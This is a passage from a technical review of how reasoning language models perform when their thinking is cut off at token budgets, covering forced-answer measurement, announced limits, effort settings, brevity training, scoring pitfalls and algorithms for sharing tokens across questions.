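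Dong and colleagues compared the two more directly, as signals for when to stop Qwen3-8B. Their hidden-state classifier predicted whether stopping at a checkpoint would be safe, meaning that it would not lose an answer that complete reasoning gets right. Its AUC was 0.69 on MATH-500 and 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. With the same limit on lost answers, a rule that mainly used forced answers saved more tokens on average:

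| Benchmark | Tokens saved using hidden states | Tokens saved using forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 14.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 18.9% | 26.0% |

The advantage varied with how they split the questions into calibration and test sets, and it disappeared in some splits. They also tried only a simple linear classifier, and a stronger one might do better. As it stands, the comparison gives no reason to think that forced answers lag behind hidden states.

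A probe can also find information that the model does not use. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied this in addition problems with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model. When we add 47 and 38, the units give 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Probes could read such carries from the hidden states about as well at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, as later.

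Dalton then tried to change the carry inside the model and checked whether only the expected digit of the answer changed. One method learned which part of the hidden state to swap between two problems. It produced the expected answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the final model and 1.6% for an earlier training stage. A second method replaced the hidden states directly and failed in all 64 pairs. The model may store carries in a more complicated way than the methods assume, or the changes may have been made in the wrong place. Reading a value from the hidden states therefore did not establish that the model was using it to produce its answer.

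A wrong forced answer therefore means only that the model could not give the correct answer at once, in the required format, after that closing text. The model may already have chosen a method that will succeed, as in the example of the binary digits of 66666, and its hidden states may indicate a good chance of success, but neither means that it has the answer. To show that the model had the answer earlier, researchers would have to use a probe to identify the answer itself, on new questions, at cuts where the forced answer was still wrong. They would also have to show that changing the relevant part of the hidden state changes the model's answer. None of these three studies ran that test.

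### Checks for each distortion

The most common check compares forced and natural answers on complete traces, but it can miss the worst problems because continued reasoning and sensitivity to wording are both strongest after early cuts. A model can pass this check even when the first few points on its curve are very inaccurate. Most checks therefore need to cover every budget, although a sample of traces is enough.

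| Possible problem | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ignores the reasoning | Replace the reasoning with an equally long piece about another question | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Reasoning continues after the cut | Record the length of each response and search it for thinking markers and words such as "wait" | Responses are longer after early cuts |
| The wording decides the answer | Force answers with two closing texts at the same cuts | The answers often differ, or one text is more accurate at small budgets |
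| The letter readout misses the answer | Record M, shuffle the options, and compare with written answers | M falls, or the model picks one letter too often |
| The cap or the parser loses answers | Count answers that reach the cap or have no readable result, and raise the cap for a sample | The count changes with the budget |
| The model works in its response | Compare forced and natural answers on complete traces | Natural answers are clearly more accurate |

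Forced answers can vary even when nothing in the setup changes. Dong and colleagues reran some of theirs with the same traces, cuts and closing text. Depending on the model and benchmark, 98.7% to 100% of the repeated answers received the same score as the originals. A difference of about a percentage point between two closing texts or two readouts may therefore come from this variation alone.

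## Is a surprise cut the same as a limit the model knows about?

A surprise cut and a known limit can give different accuracy at the same budget, because a model may write differently when its prompt, settings or training call for brevity. In most experiments so far, the model had no indication that its reasoning would end early. It might use its first 500 tokens to restate the question and list possible methods, which is reasonable if another 5,000 tokens follow but wasteful if the reasoning is cut off there.

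The early-stopping probability p_w(b) is the chance that the model answers correctly when stopped at budget b under setup w, which covers the prompt, the effort setting and any extra training. The best accuracy available at budget b is the largest p_w(b) over all the setups an operator could choose. Surprise cuts measure p_w(b) only for the ordinary setup, so their curve is a lower bound on the best available accuracy.

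### Telling the model its limit

Carlon and colleagues measured the gap for Qwen3-14B by comparing ordinary traces with traces written under a prompt that stated a limit of 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens and asked for a suitable strategy. They cut both kinds of trace at the stated limit.

Stating a token limit in the prompt made typical traces 12% to 17% shorter, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA Diamond, the median trace had about 4,490 tokens without the prompt, 3,740 with a stated limit of 512, and 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384. Only 1.9% of traces stayed within the 512-token limit. A classifier could identify the stated limit from the model's hidden states about 94% of the time at the end of the prompt, but it mostly did no better than chance once the reasoning had begun.

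Accuracy at equal budgets changed by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA Diamond and by −0.9 to +2.0 on MMLU-Pro. Only the 2.0-point gain, at 512 tokens, was clearly above zero. For this model and prompt, the surprise-cut curve is a good estimate of accuracy under an announced limit. However, the model barely adjusted to the limit it was given, so these results don't show that planning for a limit is useless.

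A second experiment compared nine sets of instructions on 500 MMLU-Pro questions, with eight traces per question for each set. Five of the instruction sets are enough to show the pattern at a 512-token cut.

| Added instruction | Median trace length | Finished by 512 tokens | Accuracy at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,083 | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| The number 512, with a note that it is not a budget | 1,020 | 21.2% | 60.0% |
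| The budget is limited (no number) | 874 | 25.0% | 60.1% |
| Reasoning will stop after exactly 512 tokens | 857 | 25.4% | 61.3% |
| Be very concise and reach a usable answer quickly | 679 | 36.4% | 63.5% |

Asking the model for an early usable answer raised accuracy by 3.8 points, more than any statement about tokens did. At a 2,048-token cut, the gain was 1.0 point, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to +2.4. Telling the model the actual cut, instead of the other number tested, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in either direction.

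The 3.8 points could come from traces that finished sooner or from better answers in traces that were still running. Carlon and colleagues separated these by pairing each concise trace with an ordinary trace for the same question and sorting the pairs by which traces had finished.

| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Gain within these pairs | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finished | 61.9% | +4.0 | +2.5 |
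| Only the concise trace finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary trace finished | 1.7% | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| Both finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Each contribution is the share of pairs multiplied by the gain within them. About two thirds of the improvement came from pairs in which both traces were still running, so the instruction did more than make the model stop sooner. Some of the 4.0-point gain in these pairs came from the instruction still being in the prompt when the model gave its forced answer. With the ordinary prompt restored for the answer, the gain was 2.7 points (0.6 to 5.0), which must come from the reasoning text.

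The order in which a model writes things can matter much more than this. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* warned its 30 models that they might be interrupted, without saying when, and interrupted them 25 tokens before the limit. One prompt was for step-by-step reasoning, and another was for a quick answer followed by verification. These are the accuracies on GSM8K with 150 tokens in total.

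| Model | Step by step | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.3% | 88.8% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 88.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 76.7% |

The first two are ordinary instruction-following models, and the third is a reasoning model, which gained little because it opened with a thinking block whichever prompt it received. At this budget, the reasoning model looked the best of the three with step-by-step prompting and the worst with answer-first prompting. A ranking of models at a small budget can therefore reflect how well one prompt suits each model.

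The benefit was smaller on harder problems. On MATH-500 with 200 tokens, answering first raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy from 46.2% to 60.4%, but R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's only from 46.0% to 47.4%.

### Low effort against high effort

GPT-OSS models have low, medium and high effort settings, but none specifies a number of tokens. Carlon and colleagues let a low- or medium-effort trace finish, noted its length, and cut a high-effort trace for the same question at that length. They then forced an answer from both. The lower-effort answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons (two models, two benchmarks, two lower settings), by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

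This way of matching favours the lower setting because it always compares the traces when the lower-effort one is ready to answer, while the high-effort one may be halfway through a calculation. At a fixed cut of 512 tokens, low effort's advantage was smaller, between 2.8 and 19.0 points. The largest advantage was for GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond.

| State at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Contribution in points |
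|---|---|---|
| Neither finished | 22.2% | +3.2 |
| Only the low-effort trace finished | 73.7% | +15.8 |
| Both finished | 4.0% | 0.0 |

In all eight comparisons, pairs where only the lower-effort trace had finished contributed the most. Pairs where neither trace had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points, and none of the accuracy differences within those pairs was clearly different from zero.

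The effort setting changes how the model begins. A classifier that saw only the first 64 tokens of a trace identified which of three effort levels was used with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.33 for guessing. For GPT-OSS-20B, lower-effort traces had more digits and operators near the start and fewer mentions of alternative strategies. But this more direct style did not clearly improve accuracy while the low-effort and higher-effort traces were both still running. Low effort helped mostly because the model had already committed to an answer.

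High effort can be more accurate than lower effort when it runs to the end, so the better setting depends on the token budget. Cutting only high-effort traces would have underestimated GPT-OSS-120B's achievable accuracy on GPQA Diamond with 512 tokens by 19 points. But lower effort produced some very confident mistakes. In 20.9% to 36.0% of the finished lower-effort traces, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of the high-effort traces cut at the same length.

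### Training a model to write less

Developers can also train a model to reason more briefly. *Settle* trained Qwen3-4B on its own settling points. The training rewarded continuing at breaks in the reasoning before the forced answer had settled, and rewarded the end-of-thinking marker at later breaks. A penalty kept the model's other predictions close to the original ones. The results below are for MATH-500, with a forced answer whenever a trace reached its cap.

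| Version of Qwen3-4B | Average tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, cut at 2,560 tokens | 2,314 | 80.8% |
| Trained, stronger pressure to stop | 2,356 | 93.7% |
| Original, cut at 4,096 tokens | 3,115 | 87.7% |
| Trained, weaker pressure to stop | 2,904 | 94.7% |
| Original, cut at 16,384 tokens | 4,829 | 95.2% |

At about 2,300 tokens, the trained model was 12.9 points more accurate than the original model with a uniform cap. Most of this gap probably comes from where the model stops, because the penalty discouraged changes to the reasoning. The trained model can stop early on one problem and continue on another. If one problem needs 500 tokens and another needs 4,000, it can finish both with an average of 2,250, but a uniform cap of 2,250 would cut off the second before it was finished.

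A cap of b tokens is different from the average number of tokens used under that cap. Some traces finish before reaching b, so the average is E[min(L, b)], where L is the length of the trace without a cap. *Settle* compares methods by average tokens used, so plotting its trained model at 2,356 tokens on a curve whose horizontal axis shows caps would mix the two quantities.

Training can change a model's reasoning as well as its length. In *ThinkPrune*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with a token limit. They stated the limit in the prompt, discarded everything the model wrote beyond it, and gave no reward if the remaining text had no correct answer. For the version that produced the shortest responses, they lowered the limit from 4,000 tokens to 2,000 in three rounds.

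| Model | Average tokens before and after | Average accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 10,355 → 3,574 | 56.8% → 57.4% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 5,914 → 3,370 | 65.7% → 63.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 8,763 → 4,494 | 85.6% → 82.4% |

These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The limit made the models' outputs shorter overall, but the models did not reliably stay within it. After the final round, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024, nearly three times the limit.

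Hou and colleagues then cut off the thinking of the original and trained versions of the two smaller models at the same budgets. The trained versions were consistently more accurate. On MATH-500, the trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B needed only about half as many thinking tokens to match the original's accuracy. Better mathematical ability cannot explain much of this, because training raised that model's accuracy without a tight limit by only 0.6 points on average.

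One example shows how the original and trained models used their tokens. Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the question is the fewest miles she can walk in February. If she starts on the 1st, she walks on ten days and covers 40 miles. If she starts on the 3rd, she walks on nine days and covers 36, the correct answer. The original model used 453 tokens to understand the question, 354 to reach 40, and 991 to check it. It was 204 tokens into a second attempt when the 2,000-token budget ran out, and it answered 40. The trained model used 166 tokens to understand the question and reached 36 after about 1,375 in total.

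Training made hesitation words such as "wait" much less frequent and words that accompany calculation slightly more frequent. Hou and colleagues argue that forced early exits overstate how much accuracy is lost by shortening reasoning, and their results support this for small models on mathematics. A surprise-cut curve measures accuracy after the first b tokens of the usual trace, but accuracy can be higher when the model uses those b tokens for a trace written to be short.

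### When partial reasoning seems worse than none

Cutting a trace can waste tokens, and it might even make a model less accurate than if it hadn't reasoned at all. In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 53% of AIME problems when told to answer without reasoning, but only 17% when it reasoned step by step with half its usual tokens. With 30% of its usual tokens, it solved 47% without reasoning and 7% with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash solved 67% without reasoning and 17% when it reasoned with a tenth of its usual tokens. Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models.

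Their method cannot establish this. They limited the number of tokens and counted a problem as solved if the model gave the correct final answer. They describe no closing text and no separate step for answering, so a model that ran out of tokens mid-calculation would have scored zero, however much it had worked out. Their score is therefore c(b), the share of traces that finish in time with a correct answer, not p(b).

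Carlon and colleagues' data show how large the difference can be. All rows are for Qwen3-14B on the same 500 MMLU-Pro questions, but the first comes from a separate set of runs.

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, forced answer | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens, missing answers counted as wrong | 18.2% |
| 512 tokens, forced answers for unfinished traces | 59.7% |

Counting missing answers as wrong makes 512 tokens of reasoning look 32 points worse than none. Forcing an answer makes it 9 points better.

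*Broken Chains* set each limit as a percentage of the tokens the model used under the same instructions, so a 50% limit is a different number of tokens for direct answers than for reasoning. The accuracy scores are also consistent with a set of 30 problems, in which case 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 correct answers. Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens, which suggests that it either shortened its reasoning drastically or did some reasoning that the limit did not count.

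Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, studied the same problem more directly. When reasoning and answer share one limit, a long trace can leave no room for the answer. On GSM8K with a shared limit of 512 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% with its thinking mode on and 93.1% with it off. Of the thinking runs, 37.4% finished, and 99.0% of those were correct. The rest were cut off, and 31.8% of those counted as correct:

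0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%.

The 31.8% also isn't forced-answer accuracy, because a program picked the answers out of the text in these runs. It searched for an answer box or a phrase such as "Final answer:", and took the last number if it found neither. Without this search, the overall score fell below 6%, which is less than the share of runs that finished correctly, so the scoring rule affected the scores of complete responses too.

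The 93.1% also doesn't measure what the model can do without reasoning, because its responses with thinking mode off averaged 152 tokens, which is enough to write out the steps of a school problem. The comparison is between a short solution and the beginning of a long one. With more tokens, thinking mode caught up. The two modes were level on GSM8K at 2,048 tokens, and thinking mode was ahead on MATH-500 at 4,096 tokens, by 71.0% to 68.6%.

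Nie and colleagues also tested giving the answer its own token budget. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B first tried each problem with thinking mode off. If it did not finish, it tried again with up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, and it was cut off at that limit on 259 of the 500 problems. Overall accuracy was 55.0% when the program looked for an answer in the cut text, and 67.2% when the model read the partial trace and wrote an answer separately. The difference is 61 problems, or about a quarter of the 259 cut traces. The model may have done further calculation in some of those answers, because the answer step had room for more than a bare number.

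The scoring rule can reverse a conclusion. In *Settle*, training with the weaker pressure to stop made Qwen3-4B finish more often, which raised its accuracy from 93.9% to 94.4% when missing answers counted as wrong. When traces that reached the cap had to give an answer, the same training lowered accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7%.

Showing that partial reasoning does harm on average would require a budget b at which p(b) is below p(0), with forced answers at both points. In Carlon and colleagues' curves for five models on two benchmarks, accuracy was higher at 512 tokens than with no reasoning in all ten cases. Traces that had already finished explain part of the rise, but not for the three Qwen3 models on GPQA Diamond, where at least 98% of traces were still running and accuracy was 3.0 to 6.1 points higher than without reasoning. These questions are multiple-choice, and the result may not carry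 over to AIME.

### When the provider hides the reasoning

Researchers cannot test many commercial models with forced answers. According to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, most recent closed models return only a summary of their reasoning, which a smaller model writes. Users still pay for the hidden tokens, so researchers can use the number of billed tokens to estimate the combined length of the reasoning and the answer.

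*Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) uses only correctness and token counts to measure separately how often a model finishes within a token limit, how often it is right when it finishes, and how many tokens it uses. Multiplying the first two gives the share of questions answered correctly within the limit.

They also put bounds on the early-stopping curve. Let T be the total number of tokens billed for a response. Responses that ended within b tokens keep their natural answers, and nothing is known about the rest, so

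Pr[T ≤ b, correct] ≤ p(b) ≤ 1 − Pr[T ≤ b, wrong].

One set of unrestricted responses is enough to calculate both bounds at every budget. But the bounds can be far apart, as the table shows for Qwen3-14B, whose reasoning is open. The table uses Carlon and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results and counts only reasoning tokens.

| Budget | Finished and correct | Finished and wrong | Bounds on p(b) | Measured p(b) |
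|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 18.2% | 2.1% | 18.2% to 97.9% | 59.7% |
| 2,048 | 58.0% | 14.1% | 58.0% to 85.9% | 72.1% |

The bounds say almost nothing at small budgets, where few traces have finished, and become useful only once most of them have.

If the provider offers effort settings, an experimenter can also run the model at each one and plot accuracy against the average number of billed tokens. This graph may be more useful to an operator, since it shows how accurate the model is at each price. But it includes only complete responses, so it cannot show when an answer became available within a trace. Cutting the summary at different points would not show this either, because a position in the summary does not correspond to a known number of tokens in the original reasoning.

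## Can a curve be predicted in advance and used to share out tokens?

A rough prediction is possible, and it can help when tokens are scarce. Suppose an operator has 100 questions and 9,600 reasoning tokens. Equal shares give each question 96 tokens, but these are wasted on a question whose curve levels off at 40 or stays at zero until 300. The operator would get more correct answers by moving tokens to questions whose curves are still rising. If question i has the curve p_i and receives b_i tokens, the aim is to maximise the expected number of correct answers,

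p₁(b₁) + p₂(b₂) + ... + p_n(b_n),

while keeping the sum of the budgets within the total. The operator needs the curves before the reasoning starts, and measuring them would cost far more than answering the questions.

### Predicting a curve from the question

Brown and colleagues trained three kinds of predictor on their GSM8K curves and difficulty labels. The first is a small neural network that reads the 1.5-billion-parameter model's hidden state for the question, taken from one of that model's 28 layers. It outputs 16 probabilities of a correct answer, one for each budget from 16 to 256 tokens. On the test questions, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.742 when the network used layer 16. The correlation was below 0.6 for the first six layers and fell to a similar level in the last eight.

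The second predictor is a fine-tuned copy of the same model that reads the question and outputs the same 16 probabilities. Its correlation was 0.444. Brown and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question contains too little information for such a detailed prediction. The weaker result more likely reflects how well the fine-tuning worked, because the hidden states also come only from the question, so the text must contain at least as much information as layer 16 does.

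If these correlations pool all 16 budgets, they also make the predictors look better than they are. Probabilities rise with the budget, so predicting the same average curve for every question would already give a positive correlation. The fine-tuned predictor had a mean squared error of 0.0795, or a typical error of 0.28. A curve that climbs from 0 to 1 rises by only 0.07 per 16 tokens on average, so errors of this size can easily make it unclear which question would gain most from the next 16 tokens.

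The third predictor only sorts questions into easy, medium and hard. Of the 1,294 test questions, 760 are medium, so always answering "medium" would be right 58.7% of the time. A fine-tuned classifier was right 66.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which received one example of each label in its prompt. The prompt may partly explain o4-mini's low score, because it included an instruction to label a question hard whenever it was possible to argue that it was.

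Nie and colleagues got similar results with 13 simple features, such as question length and topic keywords. Their predictor chose the right budget 65.0% of the time, compared with 56.6% for always choosing the most common one. On 100 test questions, its budgets used 46.6% fewer tokens than giving every question the maximum. A single smaller budget for all questions would also have saved tokens, so this figure does not show how much of the saving came from the predictions.

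### Sharing out tokens one window at a time

Brown and colleagues use a greedy algorithm to turn predicted curves into token budgets. It allocates tokens in windows of 16, always taking the best next step without planning further ahead.

1. Give every question one window.
2. For each question, calculate how much its predicted probability would rise with one more window.
3. Give a window to the question with the largest rise.
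4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the tokens run out or no question has a positive rise.

Suppose two questions have known curves over four windows. Curve A is 0.10, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55 and curve B is 0, 0, 0, 0.90. Each question starts with one window, and three more are shared out one at a time. At each step, the next window would add 0.20, then 0.15, then 0.10 to A but nothing to B, so A gets all three.

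| Extra windows for A | Extra windows for B | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.55 + 0 = 0.55 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 + 0 = 0.45 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 + 0 = 0.30 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00 |

The greedy choice yields 0.55 expected correct answers, while giving all three windows to B yields 1.00. The algorithm never gives B all three because B's curve is flat before it rises.

More tokens do not solve the problem. Six added windows are enough to take both questions to the end of their curves, and splitting them equally would yield 1.45. The greedy algorithm gives three to A, then stops with three unspent because the next window would add nothing to B. It still yields 0.55.

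Brown and colleagues also report an oracle that uses the measured curves instead of predictions. Unlike the hindsight oracles for single traces, it uses only probabilities, and it follows the same greedy steps. It is therefore not an upper limit on what perfect predictions could achieve.

### When the greedy choice is the best one

Greedy allocation, which gives each unit to the question that would gain most from it, is optimal if each extra unit a question receives adds no more than the one before. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Manh Nguyen, 2026) uses this property to share out whole responses instead of tokens. If each response is correct with probability p, one more response after the first n raises the chance of at least one correct answer by p(1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.4, successive responses add 0.40, 0.24 and 0.14. These gains can only shrink, so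 if the next response to a question would add little, later ones will not add more.

Many token curves lack this property because they are flat before they rise. *CODA* (2026), which adapts the amount of reasoning to a question's difficulty, assumes that harder questions gain at least as much as easier ones from extra tokens at any budget. The GSM8K averages contradict this at small budgets, where easy questions gain far more than hard ones.

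One remedy is to compare whole budgets instead of single steps. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) set a penalty λ for each unit of computation and choose, for each question, the budget that maximises accuracy minus the total penalty. They adjust λ until the budgets together fit the available computation. With a penalty of 0.25 per window, the best budget is one window for curve A (0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15) and four for curve B (0.90 − 1.00 = −0.10). These budgets use all five available windows, and the two accuracies sum to 1.00.

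Zhai and colleagues tested their method on how many responses to sample for each question, with a majority vote to pick the answer. The accuracy curve for voting also has a flat step, from one response to two, because two different answers tie. On 200 MATH problems, DeepSeek-V3 was right 51.8% of the time with one response and 51.7% with two. When a classifier used easily computed features of each question to distribute the responses, accuracy was 56.2% with an average of 1.87 responses per question.

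They state that pricing gives an exact solution for any finite set of questions, but A and B are a counterexample. With four windows in total, the best split gives three to A and one to B, for 0.45. No price produces this split, because as the price falls, B jumps to four windows before A gets a second. The loss is at most one correct answer overall, so it matters little in a large batch.

Finding an exact solution also takes little compute. A program can go through the questions one by one and record the best result for every number of windows spent so far. For 1,294 questions, each with 16 possible budgets and an average of six windows, this takes about 160 million steps, which is less arithmetic than a 1.5-billion-parameter model uses to generate one token.

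### Results on GSM8K

The largest gain Brown and colleagues report over equal shares is 7.9 percentage points. According to their project page, the fine-tuned difficulty classifier achieved this at an average of 96 tokens per question. This gain closed more than half the gap to the greedy oracle, so the oracle was less than 16 points better than equal shares.

To allocate tokens by difficulty class, Brown and colleagues use an exhaustive search instead of the greedy steps above. They take the average training curve of each class, try all 4,096 combinations of an easy, a medium and a hard budget, and keep the best one that fits the total. This search can jump over a flat stretch of a curve.

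The hidden-state predictor with the greedy algorithm beat equal shares up to an average of about 96 tokens per question, most clearly between 16 and 48, and became worse than equal shares somewhere between 96 and 128. There is less to gain at larger budgets, because at an average of 256 tokens equal shares already give every question the most that the curves cover. Prediction errors can still do harm there, because the greedy algorithm stops giving a question windows if its predicted curve dips slightly by mistake, even if the curve later rises a lot.

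Brown and colleagues think the three classes work better because they are less sensitive to noise. The exhaustive search could also be the reason, since the two methods differ in both prediction and search. Running the exhaustive method on the hidden-state predictions would separate the two explanations.

When tokens are scarce, the oracle gives most of them to easy questions, then to medium ones, and to hard ones last. To get the most correct answers on a tight budget, an operator therefore has to give hard questions even fewer tokens than equal shares would. The project page, however, presents the method partly as a fix for equal shares because they leave hard questions short of tokens.

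All these results come from one small model on school problems, with budgets of at most 256 tokens. The greedy algorithm's weakness probably did little harm there, because accuracy on most hard questions stayed near zero at every budget, so extra tokens would have gained little. It would matter more for problems like those Ministral-3 3B could solve only with much larger budgets.

### Can the model share out the tokens itself?

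Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems. Each exam had a token budget shared across all its problems and showed how many points each problem was worth. The models could work on the problems in any order and skip any of them.

The models mostly worked through the problems in the order given and used fewer tokens on later ones. The rank correlation between a problem's position and the tokens it received, adjusted for difficulty, was −0.17 with five problems and −0.48 with 20. When the points were random, the correlation between points and tokens was at most 0.11. In the 20-problem exams, the five smaller models made a substantial attempt at only 40% of the problems on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash at 23%. Asking the models to plan made them spread tokens more evenly, but did not shift tokens towards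 problems that were easier or worth more points.

So far, an operator cannot rely on models to share out tokens themselves. But in a shared prompt, the models also have to keep track of many problems at once, which an outside allocator avoids by running each question separately.

### Deciding after the model has started

The operator has more information once the model has produced some output than from the question alone. Manh Nguyen compared allocating responses before and after seeing some output, with an average of four responses per question. In the first approach, the model labelled each question easy or hard beforehand, and hard questions received more responses. In the second, every question received two responses, and the remaining responses went to questions where those two disagreed. The figures are averages over five benchmarks.

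| Model | Equal shares | Labelled in advance | Based on first two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5% | 42.0% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 60.3% | 62.9% |

For these models, checking for disagreement worked better than judging the question in advance. But the advance judgments came from a prompted model, and on GSM8K a trained classifier was much more accurate than a prompted one.

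Within a single trace, the equivalent is a stopping rule such as Dynasor's. It can adjust to a trace that goes unusually well or badly, which a prediction based only on the question cannot do. But the checks use tokens, and the operator does not know in advance how many tokens will be used in total.

### A fixed budget is hard to beat

Dong and colleagues compared a learned stopping rule with the simplest alternative, which is to give every question the same fixed budget. Their rule forces an answer at up to 14 checkpoints and estimates whether stopping is safe from eight features, including the model's confidence in the answer, how long the answer has stayed the same, and how often words such as "wait" appear in the reasoning.

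Both methods were tuned to lose the correct answer by stopping early on at most 5% of all questions. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed budget saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule 22.7%. The gap between the methods varies widely by task, as the results for Qwen3-32B show.

| Benchmark | Saved by fixed budget | Saved by learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 33.6% | 50.6% |
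| MATH-500 | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4.7% | 19.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 33.4% | 19.2% |

On GPQA Diamond, the two Qwen3 models settled on the correct answer only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens in a tenth of the questions they eventually got right. A fixed budget has to be long enough for most of these questions, while the learned rule can stop the other traces earlier.

On MMLU-Pro, the same point came at about 2,000 to 3,100 tokens, so the fixed budget could be much shorter. The four models got 18% to 41% of the questions wrong even with complete reasoning, and stopping early on those questions saves tokens without losing any correct answers. A fixed budget cuts every long trace short, but under the learned rule, a trace that would end in a wrong answer may keep running because its answers keep changing.

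Rules that relied on a single signal, such as confidence or repeated answers, did worse. Even when Dong and colleagues chose among four of these rules for each task, the chosen rule saved less than a fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that is sometimes strong when the answer is wrong needs a very cautious threshold to stay within the 5% limit, so the rule rarely stops a trace early.

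Which method is better also depends on how much loss the operator accepts and what the checks cost. In eight of the 15 combinations, the better method changed at least once as the limit on loss rose from 5% to 20%. If a provider charges a quarter of the output price for text the operator must resend at each check, the fixed budget is better than the 14-checkpoint rule in every combination. When checks could reuse the cached reasoning, using a sample of questions from the task to choose between the two methods raised the average saving to 23.7%.

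### Rules that fail on a new task

A budget or rule tuned on one task may be unsafe on another. Dong and colleagues moved each method between benchmarks without retuning it, across 44 pairs of old and new tasks. The fixed budget and the learned rule each lost more than 5% of the questions in 18 pairs, with worst losses of 50.8% and 45.0% respectively.

Most failures came from moving to a task with longer traces. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed budget tuned on GSM8K lost 22.6% of the MATH-500 questions, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. Moving to a task with shorter traces was usually safe but wasteful. The fixed budget then saved an average of 6.7%, compared with 24.3% after tuning on the new task.

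Retuning on questions from the new task brought the average loss below 5% in all 44 pairs. Retuning requires at least 59 questions with known answers. If a method's true loss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no losses in 59 questions would be 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048, just under the 5% error rate that Dong and colleagues allow. With 58 questions it would be 0.051. A sample of 50 is therefore too small to justify any early stopping, even if it contains no losses.

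Brown and colleagues trained and tested their curve predictors only on GSM8K, so we don't know how well the predictors work elsewhere.

### Ten stopping methods with the checks counted

Papers on stopping methods often report how many reasoning tokens a method saves without counting the tokens it uses to check whether to stop. Nguyen and colleagues replayed ten stopping methods on the same stored traces from five models and eight benchmarks, and counted every token the methods generated. No method was best across all the models and benchmarks. The methods that preserved accuracy often used many tokens on checks, while stopping aggressively often reduced accuracy a lot.

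Their efficiency score multiplies two fractions. The first is the method's accuracy gain over no reasoning divided by the hindsight oracle's gain. The second is the oracle's token count divided by the method's, capped at 1. A method that matched the oracle would score 1. The table gives averages for GPT-OSS-20B on mathematics and science, where accuracy was 38.1% with no reasoning and 82.4% with complete reasoning.

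| Method | What it monitors | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty about the next tokens | 82.4% | 0.191 |
| PUMA | Redundant steps, then a trial answer | 79.9% | 0.278 |
| DEER | Confidence in trial answers | 77.3% | 0.381 |
| CoDE-Stop | How confidence changes | 60.1% | 0.254 |
| TERMINATOR | Hidden states | 45.0% | 0.089 |

Statistical Early Exit kept the full accuracy but used nearly as many tokens as complete reasoning. DEER had the best score of the ten methods compared here, but lost five points of accuracy. TERMINATOR lost most of the benefit of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues had retrained it on mathematics problems, so the original version might do better.

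Other tasks were harder. On programming problems, the best score was below 0.15 for every model except Gemma 4 E4B. On TruthfulQA and HaluEval, Qwen3.5-4B was right 46.5% of the time with DEER and 52.4% of the time with no reasoning. On the two models that Nguyen and colleagues examined in detail, most methods failed most often by stopping before the model had a reliable answer.

The scores look lower than they should because the hindsight oracle gets credit for lucky guesses. They also don't show whether the methods are worth using, because the tables don't include a fixed budget for comparison, and a fixed budget beat most single-signal rules in Dong and colleagues' tests.
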